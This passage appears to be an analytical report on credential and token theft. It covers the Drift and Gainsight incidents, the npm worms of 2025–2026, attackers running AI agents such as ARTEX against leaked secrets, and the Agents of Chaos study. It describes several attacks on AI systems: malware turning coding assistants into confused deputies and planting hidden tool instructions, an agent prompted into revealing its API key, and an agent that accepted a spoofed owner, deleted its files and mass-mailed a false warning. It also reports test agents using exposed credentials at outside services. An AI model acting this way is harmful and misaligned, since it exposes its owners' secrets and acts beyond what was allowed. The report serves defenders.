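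On 19 November 2025 Salesforce noticed requests that used Gainsight's OAuth tokens but did not come from Gainsight's IP addresses. It revoked the tokens and removed the application. Gainsight at first knew of three affected organisations, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce Instances Hacked via Gainsight Integrations*. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* reported the attackers' claim that ShinyHunters had used secrets stolen in the Drift breach. The claim was plausible, because Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift theft and this time Larsen did hold ShinyHunters responsible.

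The age of the tokens makes the story much less convincing. Prem Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, writes in *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* that on 20 November 2025 someone claiming to be the attacker emailed Mandiant a file of 285 tokens. The oldest dated from October 2017 and the newest from August 2023. By late November only about 23 per cent of them still existed in Gainsight's systems, because customers had replaced the rest over the years. The complete set could have existed there only in or around August 2023. The attackers' behaviour also fits an old list. On 22 October they tested about 250 of the tokens in bulk, as one would to find out which still worked, and from 16 to 19 November they used the live ones.

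The Drift intrusion began in March 2025, about nineteen months after the newest of these tokens. If the group had used keys stolen in that intrusion to break into Gainsight and copy its current tokens, the file should have contained newer ones. A connection is still possible, for instance if an old copy of the list was in a file that the Drift thieves reached in 2025. But nobody has found such a copy, and Gainsight did not find the set of tokens in its current systems or its backups.

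Mandiant and a second security firm, CrowdStrike, could not identify the source. They found no evidence that the tokens came from Gainsight, but its logs went back only one year, so they were very unlikely to find evidence of a theft in 2023. Gainsight's *Mandiant Investigation Summary* makes an even narrower claim, that the logs held no evidence of an active intruder. Gainsight has an interest in this finding, though it says it acted on the assumption that the tokens had leaked from its own systems. The link to Drift is still only the attackers' claim, with some circumstantial support and a fair amount of evidence against it.

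Two later cases fit the predicted pattern better. In January 2026 the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands, and IT Brew cites reporting by BleepingComputer that the attackers were using data from the Drift theft. Two months later ShinyHunters claimed to have entered Telus Digital, a Canadian outsourcing company, with Google Cloud credentials it had found in the Drift records. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BleepingComputer had confirmed that a sample from the group contained call-centre records. The sample is good evidence that the group had Telus data, but it doesn't show how the group got in, which CPO Magazine notes Telus Digital had not disclosed. If the claim is true, credentials in the stolen data still worked months after Drift's own tokens had stopped working.

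### One supplier with everyone's tokens

A company can limit what its own token permits, but it has little control over how well the supplier guards that token. An intruder needs about the same effort to break into a supplier whether it holds ten customers' tokens or thousands. A company may remain exposed even after leaving the supplier, because a token that nobody revokes can keep working after the contract ends. Mandiant found one Drift victim that may have been a former customer, though it had not confirmed this.

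One advantage of central storage is that the supplier can cancel all the tokens at once. Salesloft replaced the client keys it managed for OAuth connections, which invalidated all the affected tokens. It could not do the same for customers who had connected Drift with API keys. They had to revoke the key themselves in each outside service, and anyone who missed Salesloft's message stayed exposed.

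A similar theft took place in June 2026 at Klue, a market intelligence platform that connects to its customers' sales systems, though by its victims' accounts the attack did not depend on an AI agent. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) summarises an account published by one of the victims, the security company Huntress. On 11 June the attackers got into Klue's servers with an API credential that Klue had created for a prototype and forgotten when it abandoned the project. They installed code that collected customers' OAuth tokens for Salesforce, Slack, Google Drive and other services, and used the tokens to copy sales records.

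*Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports at least five security companies among the victims as of 22 June. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, lists more than a dozen organisations in its *Cybersecurity Alert*, including HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws and had already lost data through Drift.

Klue removed the code and sent its customers a general alert on 13 June, without saying which of them the theft had affected. Three days later, Huntress staff began receiving emails with the subject line "top secret email" that gave the company 48 hours to contact the thieves.

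## Stolen publishing tokens that spread by themselves: the npm worms of 2025

The thieves who took Drift's tokens had to search the stolen records for further keys. A worm, a program that copies itself from one system to the next, can automate both the search and the next break-in. In September 2025, a worm spread through npm, the largest public registry of JavaScript code. It stole the tokens programmers use to publish their code, then published copies of itself under their names.

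### How a stranger's token reaches a developer's machine

Most applications consist largely of packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. Most packages also depend on other packages. When a maintainer releases a new version of a package, their computer sends the code and a publishing token to npm. npm checks that the token is valid and covers that package, but it cannot tell whether the sender is the maintainer or a thief.

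npm does scan new releases for malware, but the volume limits what scanning can do. GitHub, which runs npm, writes in *Securing the open source supply chain across GitHub* that people publish over 30,000 packages a day. A human reviews each detection before the company acts, because a false-alarm rate of even 1 per cent would disrupt hundreds of honest releases daily.

A project usually lists the packages it needs with a range of acceptable versions. Unless the developer has fixed exact versions, the install command fetches the newest ones in range, along with everything they depend on. Packages can also include install scripts, which for most of npm's history ran automatically. Installing one package may therefore run code from someone the developer has never heard of.

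AI coding agents routinely install packages as they write and test software, often with standing permission to run such commands. When an agent does ask first, it shows the user the package's name, which is the same for a malicious release. Agents also typically work on machines that hold the developer's own tokens. It is unknown how much agents have contributed to the spread, because published victim counts do not separate installations by agents from those by people.

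### Nx: malware that asked AI tools for help

Nx is a tool for building large software projects, with about 6 million installs a week. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account, Strumpflohner traces the attack to an automatic check on the titles of code changes proposed to Nx's GitHub repository. The check treated each title as part of a command, so an outsider could put commands in a title and the check would run them. It also had permission to change the repository, because it ran under an old default that GitHub had tightened in 2023 for new repositories only. The attackers used this access to make the release process send them Nx's npm token. Snyk estimates that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, generated the contribution that introduced the flaw.

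On 26 August 2025 the attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages. The packages stayed up for four hours according to Nx, and just over five according to Kurmi (2025) of the security company StepSecurity. Genuine Nx releases came with a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where and how a package was built. The Nx team recognised the malicious versions because they had no attestation, but npm did not require one and still installed them.

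The malware copied GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other settings from each machine and posted them in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account. It also looked for three AI coding tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the tool with permission prompts switched off and told it to list files likely to contain secrets. The tool had the same disk access as its user, which made it a confused deputy.

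This worked poorly. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that about half of the victims had such a tool installed, though many copies were badly configured. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's attempts failed because by default it could not read files outside its working folder, and in many other cases the tools searched only Nx's own files. GitGuardian (2025), a company that detects leaked secrets, found that 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the list. GitGuardian credits the tools' refusals, but Wiz's breakdown suggests that ordinary restrictions and faults mattered at least as much.

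Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken with the tools' help. The malware's ordinary code leaked over 2,000.

Most of the damage came later, because the stolen tokens kept working. GitHub took down the public repositories, but more than 24 hours later almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens were still valid. On 28 August the attackers used such tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 of these, from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767. The share of valid tokens fell to roughly 5 per cent only when GitHub revoked them in bulk, around 30 August. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations about the leak, and the vast majority had not known they were affected.

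### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

The Nx malware stole npm tokens but did not publish anything with them. In mid-September, a worm appeared that used stolen tokens to publish copies of itself, without involving an AI agent. Its creators named it Shai-Hulud, after the sandworms in *Dune*. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), the malware searched a machine for credentials and posted them on GitHub, then logged in to npm as the developer, inserted itself into her other packages and published them. Anyone who installed one of those packages could start the cycle again.

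CISA puts the total at over 500 packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* gives 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions, so CISA's figure probably counts versions. Apiiro's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Ongoing Package Supply Chain Worm* (2025), a security vendor's early analysis, says that the attackers got in with maintainers' credentials exposed in earlier incidents, but does not establish which ones.

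This wave ended after GitHub removed the infected releases and npm began to block uploads that contained known traces of the malware, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. The block stopped the worm from spreading even where it still held working tokens, but a new version without those traces would get through until somebody had analysed it.

### The second wave, November 2025

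A modified version appeared in November. It ran before a package had finished installing, and if it failed to steal or spread, it could try to destroy the user's home directory. NCSC New Zealand's *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025), a government alert of 25 November, reported almost 500 affected packages. IT Pro reported around 700, including some from the software companies Zapier, PostHog and Postman.

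The repository counts are much larger. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, counted over 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 GitHub users. These held stolen secrets rather than infected software, and at the peak about 1,000 new ones appeared every half hour. If the worm found no working credentials on a machine, it searched GitHub for those it had stolen from earlier victims and used them, according to Breached.Company, a security news site. One victim's secrets could therefore appear under another's account, so the counts don't measure the number of victims.

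GitHub revoked tokens and hid the repositories, which slowed the wave, but on 26 November Wiz still saw valid secrets from hundreds of organisations. Corgea, a security vendor, suggests that the attackers were hurrying to use npm's old-style tokens before GitHub cancelled them all on 9 December, though there is no direct evidence for this.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose each stolen credential yields on average R more that the thief can use. The expected total, including the first, is then 1 + R + R² + R³ + ⋯. If R is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − R), or 5 when R = 0.8. If R is above 1, the sum grows without limit. When R = 1.5, the first theft and ten further generations give an expected total of (1.5¹¹ − 1)/0.5, or about 171 credentials.

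Small improvements can therefore have a large effect when R is near 1. Suppose that a stolen credential leads to five others, of which 30 per cent still work when the worm tries them. R is then 1.5. If faster revocation halves that share, R falls to 0.75 and the expected total is 4.

For an npm worm, R is roughly the product of four numbers:

- the machines that install a release published with the stolen token before npm removes it
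- the share of those machines on which the malware runs
- the publishing tokens on each machine
- the share of those tokens with which the worm can still publish

Halving any of these four factors halves R. Removing infected versions quickly and waiting a few days before adopting new ones both lower the first. Blocking install scripts lowers the second. Keeping tokens off developers' machines lowers the third, and short token lifetimes and two-factor authentication lower the fourth.

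The Nx theft allows a rough measurement of one generation. GitGuardian found over 1,100 valid credentials in the first leak and 11,168 in the private repositories that the attackers then exposed, or about ten for each credential in the first leak. This ratio indicates how much a GitHub token can expose when nobody revokes it for two days. It is not a worm's reproduction number (R), because the attackers chose what to open and many of the new credentials could not have opened anything similar.

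The formula also assumes that every credential the worm finds is new and roughly like the others. But ten build servers may share one company token, and a worm that finds that token on all ten has gained only one credential. Counting each find separately therefore overstates R, and the error grows as the worm returns to organisations it has already stolen from.

Reach also varies greatly between tokens. If 99 stolen tokens in 100 lead to no others and one leads to 150, R is 1.5, but the outcome depends mainly on whether the worm finds that one token. According to Wiz figures reported in Security Boulevard's *The Latest Shai-Hulud Malware is Faster and More Dangerous* (2025), some of the packages affected in the second wave were present in roughly 27 per cent of cloud and code environments, which fits this pattern.

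Stolen credentials can still be used after the round of infections that captured them. The November worm reused credentials that had been stolen earlier. GitGuardian reports that 64 per cent of the secrets that were valid in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026, so a worm can use an old leak to start spreading again years later.

### Publishing without a stored token

In September 2025, GitHub planned to allow publishing only from a maintainer's own machine with a second login factor, with tokens that last seven days, or through "trusted publishing". The eventual limit on tokens was looser. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) set a default of seven days for new publishing tokens and a maximum of 90 days, where there had been no maximum before. A worm that publishes within minutes has enough time to use even a seven-day token.

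Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. The maintainer tells npm which repository and automated release process may publish a package. When that process runs, the build system sends npm a signed statement of its identity through the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, and npm returns a short-lived credential. npm also attaches a provenance attestation to the release. According to The Hacker News (2025), these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". Nx adopted trusted publishing after its own breach and also required a person to approve each release with a second factor.

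The second precaution proved important. On 11 May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used family of web development libraries, through TanStack's own trusted release process. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* describes how an outsider's proposed change triggered an automated job that could write to a cache, a store of files that the release process also used. The attackers' code stayed in the cache for eight hours, until a maintainer merged an ordinary change and the release process loaded it. The code then took the build system's identity tokens from memory and exchanged them with npm for publishing credentials.

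TanStack's own system built the releases while the attackers' code was running inside it, so the releases had valid attestations. Checking for a missing attestation, which had revealed the Nx attack, would therefore not have exposed this one. Runtime Verification (2026), a company that checks software by mathematical methods, puts the dangerous window for installing the releases at six minutes. Short-lived credentials give little protection when an attacker's code is running in the system as it issues them.

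The worm then spread to other packages, including some linked to the AI company Mistral. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* lists OpenAI among the companies that confirmed exposure. A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for the attack. The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day, so anyone could build a variant.

Ordinary account theft also still worked. Eight days later, attackers used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, mostly from the AntV family of charting tools, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026). They published nearly all of the versions within 22 minutes.

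In August a worm called ChainDrop combined the two methods. It began in the release process of keyv, a data storage package with 154 million weekly downloads, and went out through trusted publishing. It then spread using any npm tokens it found. *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian report based on StepSecurity's analysis, counts 2,212 malicious versions of 444 packages. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the packages' combined installs, which measure possible reach, not infections. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports a much higher package count from the security company Aikido, and the difference remains unexplained.

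### Coding assistants and agent libraries as targets

During 2026 the malware also began to change the settings of AI coding tools. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a February campaign of at least 19 packages, some with misspelt names of AI tools. The malware added a fake Model Context Protocol tool server to the settings of assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each containing hidden instructions for the assistant to read key files and leave copies for the malware to collect. The malware also took API keys for nine language model providers. Socket, the security company that found the campaign, described what the code could do, but it is not clear how often an assistant followed these instructions.

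The TanStack malware and ChainDrop used such settings for a simpler purpose, to stay on the machine. Akamai notes that the TanStack malware's entries in Claude Code and the code editor VS Code survive the removal of the infected package. The malware can therefore still start with the developer's next session.

The clearest example of an attack on software that AI agents run on came on 8 October 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of the package developers use to access Tensorlake. Tensorlake is a cloud service that runs AI agents and the code they write in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain any damage. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the sandboxes did not help because developers install the package outside them, on their own machines and servers, and the malware ran during installation.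 It looked for npm and GitHub tokens and for the configuration files of AI tools. Researchers detected it about 11 minutes after publication. The package averages about 12,000 downloads a week, or roughly 13 in 11 minutes if they are evenly spread, so early detection probably kept the number of infections small.

### What the later defences leave open

In *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*, GitHub lists the measures it added in 2026. Several act directly on the factors that make up R.

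| Measure | What it lowers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staged publishing (May): a person must approve each release with a second factor | Releases that a stolen credential can produce | Maintainers have to opt in |
| Install scripts off by default in npm version 12 (announced in June) | Installations on which malware runs | Malware can still run when the application starts |
| Three-day wait before the update tool Dependabot proposes a new version (July) | Installations before removal | Does not cover packages that a person or agent installs directly |

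Staged publishing might have stopped the TanStack releases, since the attackers did not have a maintainer's second factor. But a maintainer who has just merged a change expects a release and might approve it without checking its contents.

Attackers have also looked for ways around the block on install scripts. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports on an October 2026 worm that reached 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners. It hid its starting command in a file that npm uses to compile certain packages, so it could run during installation without declaring an install script. A defence that looks only for declared scripts would miss it. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September four releases got past npm's malware scan even though they contained an already documented Shai-Hulud payload.

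Revoking stolen tokens is still necessary, but it has become riskier. In 2025, CISA advised replacing all developer credentials immediately. The TanStack malware leaves behind a running program that wipes the user's home directory if someone revokes the stolen token, and the Tensorlake malware could do the same under some conditions. A victim now has to isolate the machine or remove that program before revoking the token, which gives the thief more time to use it.

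Replacing the stolen token may not end the intruder's access either. In November 2026 an attacker used 4,837 GitHub accounts they had already hijacked to place a secret-stealing script in other people's projects, according to the Russian report *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). The security company SafeDep found malicious changes in 8,093 repositories, and Aikido confirmed that the script ran in at least 1,806. The report does not describe the script as a worm.

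The script could collect the short-lived identity tokens that build systems use in place of stored keys. The attacker could use these tokens to open sessions on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, create permanent Amazon keys and change a cloud account's trust rules. The attacker could then keep access even after the victim replaced every credential the script had stolen. Accounts hit in a similar campaign in October were about 1,000 times as likely as others to appear in this one, though Aikido has not attributed both to the same attacker.

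## AI agents that break in with leaked keys, 2026

The npm worms followed fixed instructions to find and use tokens. In 2026 attackers began giving this work to AI agents, which can choose where to look and correct failed requests. In these cases the impostor is an agent signing in with someone else's credential.

### Five minutes from search to theft

Many of the reported cases involve ARTEX, a program for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it on GitHub on 26 July 2026. The operator types a goal in ordinary language. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, one agent breaks the goal into milestones, a planning agent assigns short tasks, and worker agents carry them out with real tools. Each discovery goes into a shared record, which restarts the planning agent. ARTEX has no language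 model of its own, so the operator connects one from a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application secret is a password for a program. A company might register a backup tool with Entra ID, and the tool signs in every night with its secret. The secret alone is enough to sign in, because nobody is there to type a code from a phone. Programmers sometimes leave these secrets in a settings file and publish it with their code.

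In the fastest case, an agent searched public code on GitHub, found such a secret and signed in to Entra ID as the application that owned it. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store keys and passwords. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) adds that a batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of its interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent succeeded with the right version and the same secrets.

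Reaching a key store so early makes an intruder dangerous, because a secret that can read the store also gives access to everything the stored keys open.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from a single observed case and is not an average. Help Net Security attributes this intrusion to the ARTEX software, while Cybersecurity360 notes that Microsoft attributes it to agentic software in general.

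The 28 seconds are limited evidence of an agent at work, because a skilled person or a script with a fallback could also correct a version number in that time. Microsoft made a better argument about a later intrusion at an internet provider, in which the attackers used a similar framework called CyberStrikeAI. When a connection was blocked, they built a way around it within minutes. Microsoft considered AI assistance very likely because nobody could have scripted that workaround in advance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*, the evidence still did not establish that the software had acted entirely on its own.

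### Three hours to an administrator's rights

The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* quotes a 13 November FBI alert warning that some ARTEX intrusions had gone "from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours". Privileged access is roughly an administrator's rights. Like Microsoft's five minutes, this figure describes the fastest cases, but Microsoft's measures the time to the first theft of data, which required no administrator's rights.

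The FBI's figure may come from intrusions that Microsoft had already described. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, Microsoft reported in October that Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had carried out several intrusions in under three hours each. ConnectWise sells software to firms that run other companies' computer systems, and its cloud applications could sign in to those companies' Microsoft 365 tenants. Storm-0940 obtained the credentials of several of these applications, but it is not known how.

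The same group also tried guessing passwords. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 151,000 guesses against 327 accounts, all of which failed. By contrast, the group made over 200 sign-ins in less than four minutes with four of the stolen application credentials.

It tried to enter more than 2,250 tenants in all. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* stresses that this is the number of attempts, not breaches. The security company Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants, with more than 300 successes, and Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone took data. But in one tenant, an application gave itself the highest administrator role, and the intruders planted new secrets valid until 2028, which would have kept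 working if only the stolen credential had been cancelled.

How much of this needed AI is unclear. The sign-ins went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked to Huntress like a script running through a list. People were still directing some of the campaigns. The security company CrowdStrike found that another group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human operator steering the agents at key points. It confirmed that the intruders had acted inside nine of them, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

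Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, but by then other users had made more than 12,000 copies. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that had used it, including Salt Typhoon, known for spying on telephone companies.

### Google's six-hour campaign

Google's analysts published a case in September 2026 in which an attacker, probably after money, used AI agents to collect thousands of third parties' credentials. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of the year, and used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and run the campaign in under six hours. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the agents managed the scanning for weak points, fixed problems as they arose and switched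 internet addresses without manual help.

The agents ran inside the first victim's cloud, so their requests came from that organisation's IP addresses. A company checking the source of these requests would have seen a respectable business, whereas the Drift thieves had connected from rented servers and Tor.

Google also found an exposed server running a system called Recon, which held more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. Its dashboard sorted and tested them in real time. The total includes every secret collected, whether or not it still worked.

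A smaller operation called Zerofot gathered 2,975 keys that it had confirmed as valid between 5 April and 23 May. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) explains that Zerofot's operator built its scanner with two AI coding tools and told one of them that the work was for an authorised security exercise. Once written, a scanner like this can collect keys as a conventional program, without AI.

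In September Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. By November it had found a server whose software compared versions of web applications, looked for flaws and launched attacks without human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). That system exploited software flaws, so it does not show how independently agents work with stolen keys.

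### METR's key, and keys that pay for more theft

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had a control page for one of its agents exposed on the internet. An attacker found the page, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

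In this case the agent belonged to the victim, METR, and nothing in the account suggests that the attacker used one. METR's agent was a confused deputy that gave its key to a stranger who had merely reached the page. A login on the page would have kept the attacker out. Having a separate program add the key to outgoing requests, so that the agent never saw it, might have protected the key, though an intruder could still have run up a bill by giving the agent work.

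Keys to AI models are particularly useful to attackers who run agents, because agents consume a lot of paid computation. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon recorded ARTEX agents that searched for exposed AI applications, took their API keys, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The pooled keys covered the cost of further searching, so the agents, unlike the npm worms, did not have to copy themselves onto victims' machines. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the operators had the agents grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

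Amazon had only the agents' own records, so it could not confirm what they claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Google's incident responders, however, have seen stolen AI access lead to fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. The owner of a stolen key may also have to explain the requests made with it, because the model provider records them under the owner's account.

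### Eight planted keys out of nine

GitGuardian ran a controlled test of how well an ARTEX agent finds leaked secrets. The company built a simulated GitHub repository containing nine credentials, some in settings files and others in old versions of the code or on side branches. The agent had no special tool for detecting secrets. In some prompts, GitGuardian told the agent to look for secrets, and in others it asked only for an assessment of the repository's security.

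In every run where it investigated, the agent found eight of the nine keys. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt had not mentioned credentials. One of the keys it found had been removed from the code in the next revision, as if a programmer had noticed the mistake and deleted the line. GitHub keeps earlier revisions, so deleting the line hides the key only from casual readers, and the key still works.

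GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it has an interest in making the danger look large, and one of its employees wrote the sponsored article that reports the result. The test also used a single small repository that certainly contained something to find. It therefore provides little evidence about how often an agent would find a working key among millions of real repositories, or whether it would do so more cheaply than an ordinary scanner.

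The model declined to use the credentials, so the test ended with their discovery. Such a refusal gives some protection, but attackers choose which model to use. The FBI found that attackers running ARTEX most often used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which was cheap and showed no observable guardrails when the attackers described the work as penetration testing.

Other models have used such keys without a criminal directing them. In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test run by the firm Irregular. SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies*, a commentary, explains that in two cases Gemini used a working credential from a public code repository, and in the third it guessed a password. Google said Gemini stopped once it was inside. In July, OpenAI's test agents used exposed credentials at four outside services.

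### A valid sign-in and less time to notice it

As with Drift's stolen tokens, the victim's logs show a known application signing in, so alarms that count failed logins don't go off. In the Storm-0940 campaign, the successful sign-ins required no guessing, and the 151,000 wrong guesses were easy to see but achieved nothing.

The agent's behaviour after signing in is much easier to notice. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft found ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and produces bursts of varied requests and rapid retries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also finds that such attack frameworks sacrifice stealth for speed, but warns that later ones may not. An application that has read the same two keys every night for a year should not suddenly list the whole store or use the wrong version of the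 interface. An alert on either could expose the impostor, but in the five-minute case the system would have had to block access automatically, because the data would probably have gone before an analyst read the alert.

GitGuardian argues that the change is in the time between a leak and its first abuse. Microsoft's five minutes do not measure this, because the count starts when the agent begins its search. The secret could have been public for years by then, and that time also matters to the key's owner.

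If a thief's search reaches a repository about once a month, at random times, a newly leaked key goes unfound for a month on average. Whether the break-in then takes five minutes or three hours hardly matters. If thirty thieves search independently at that rate, the average falls to a day. Agents probably shorten the time from leak to break-in mostly by letting more people search more often and by working out what an unfamiliar key opens. The cases support this explanation, but none of them includes a comparison of how long keys went unfound before and after agents came into use.

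GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code during 2025, about 78,500 a day and 34 per cent more than the year before. Deleting leaked keys from the code is clearly not enough, and whether owners can revoke them fast enough is a separate problem.

### No chain of deceived agents

No agent in these cases deceived another agent that then passed the error on. The attackers' agents worked for their real operators, and the systems that let them in were mostly ordinary identity services, which accepted genuine credentials. METR's agent gave a stranger what he asked for, but no other agent is known to have acted on the result.

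An agent that signs in as a trusted application could in principle also send other agents instructions in that application's name, like the forged payment order in the travel example. No investigator has reported this in the intrusions described here.

The attackers' own agents came closest to being deceived. Amazon got its records from decoys that imitated services for reaching AI models. The ARTEX agents sent their requests, including their working memory, to these decoys as if a real model would answer. The agents had tested the keys they stole, but they evidently had no reliable way to check what was receiving their requests.

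## An agent that mistook a stranger for its owner: the Agents of Chaos study

In February 2026 a researcher took control of an AI agent by changing a display name on the chat service Discord to the owner's name. Anyone on Discord can change their display name, so the attack didn't require a real secret, such as the keys or tokens that intruders had in the earlier cases. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports the attack as one of eleven case studies. In two of the others, the deceived agent passed on a stranger's false alarm or rules a stranger had planted to people and other agents.

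### Six agents and twenty researchers

The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to chat services, files and tools so that the model can work as a personal assistant. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had access to email and could run any command on its own virtual machine. Each was also on one of two Discord servers, where its owner and other people could message it.

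An OpenClaw agent keeps its instructions, personality and long-term memory in plain text files. OpenClaw shows the instruction files to the model at every turn, and the agent can edit all of them. Anyone who persuades an agent to rewrite these files can therefore change how it behaves in later conversations.

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break the agents by any method they chose. They looked for single counterexamples, since one successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. They did not measure how often attacks succeed or document every failed attempt, so the study can't be used to estimate how often an agent would accept a false name.

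The setup also departed from OpenClaw's security advice. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted operator per gateway, the program that links agents to chat services. If several people can message an agent that has tools, each of them can direct it to do anything it has permission to do, so OpenClaw does not support sharing an agent among people who distrust one another. The researchers shared their agents this way and gave them wider permissions than the default settings allow.

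### A new channel with no history

Every Discord account has a numeric user ID that stays the same when the user changes their display name. The researcher, who was not Ash's owner, first asked Ash repeatedly for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to deal further with that account and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash detected that the user ID had not changed and refused.

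The researcher then opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". This time Ash accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof that the researcher was its owner. It complied with a request to shut down its system and deleted the files that held its memory, character, tool settings and records of people. The researcher also changed the agent's name and inserted instructions that reassigned administrative access. The published logs include a recovery session after the attack.

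Ash's suspicion did not carry over because it existed only in the text of the first conversation. A language model works from whatever text the software gives it, and OpenClaw's *Session management* explains that each room or channel has its own session, whose messages do not appear in other sessions. This keeps one person's conversation from leaking into someone else's. But OpenClaw warns that the separation is only a privacy measure, and that a session's identifier shows where a message belongs, not what its sender may do.

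Ash could have saved a warning in its memory files, which are meant to outlast a single conversation, but according to the study no such warning reached the new channel. A warning would have been a weak defence anyway, since the stranger could have returned with a new account. In the first channel, Ash seems to have compared the ID of "Chris" with the ID of the person it had just refused. A match shows only that two messages came from the same account, not which account belongs to the owner, and Ash had no earlier message to compare in the new, empty channel.

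Several researchers tried and failed to pose as the owner before one succeeded this way. A tester who stopped after Ash refused in the first channel would have concluded that a false name could not fool it.

### One false name and a mailing list

On 19 February, nine days after the takeover, Natalie Shapira used the same trick. Posing as Chris, she falsely told Ash that a person she called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him, and told it to warn all his email contacts and ask other agents to write about it. Ash sent the warning to its full mailing list and beyond. It also tried to post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. According to the heading of the published log, Ash contacted more than 52 agents.

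Within minutes, several participants in the study wrote to Shapira about the urgent message. Checking the sender would not have helped them, because Ash did send the email. As with the forged payment order in the travel example, only the first identity in the chain was false. The study does not report that any other agent repeated the accusation.

### A rulebook that a stranger could edit

On 11 February, the day after the takeover, a researcher named Negev persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. The text went on a GitHub Gist, a web page for sharing short documents, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. Negev could still edit the page, which made it possible to change the rules Ash read without touching Ash's own files.

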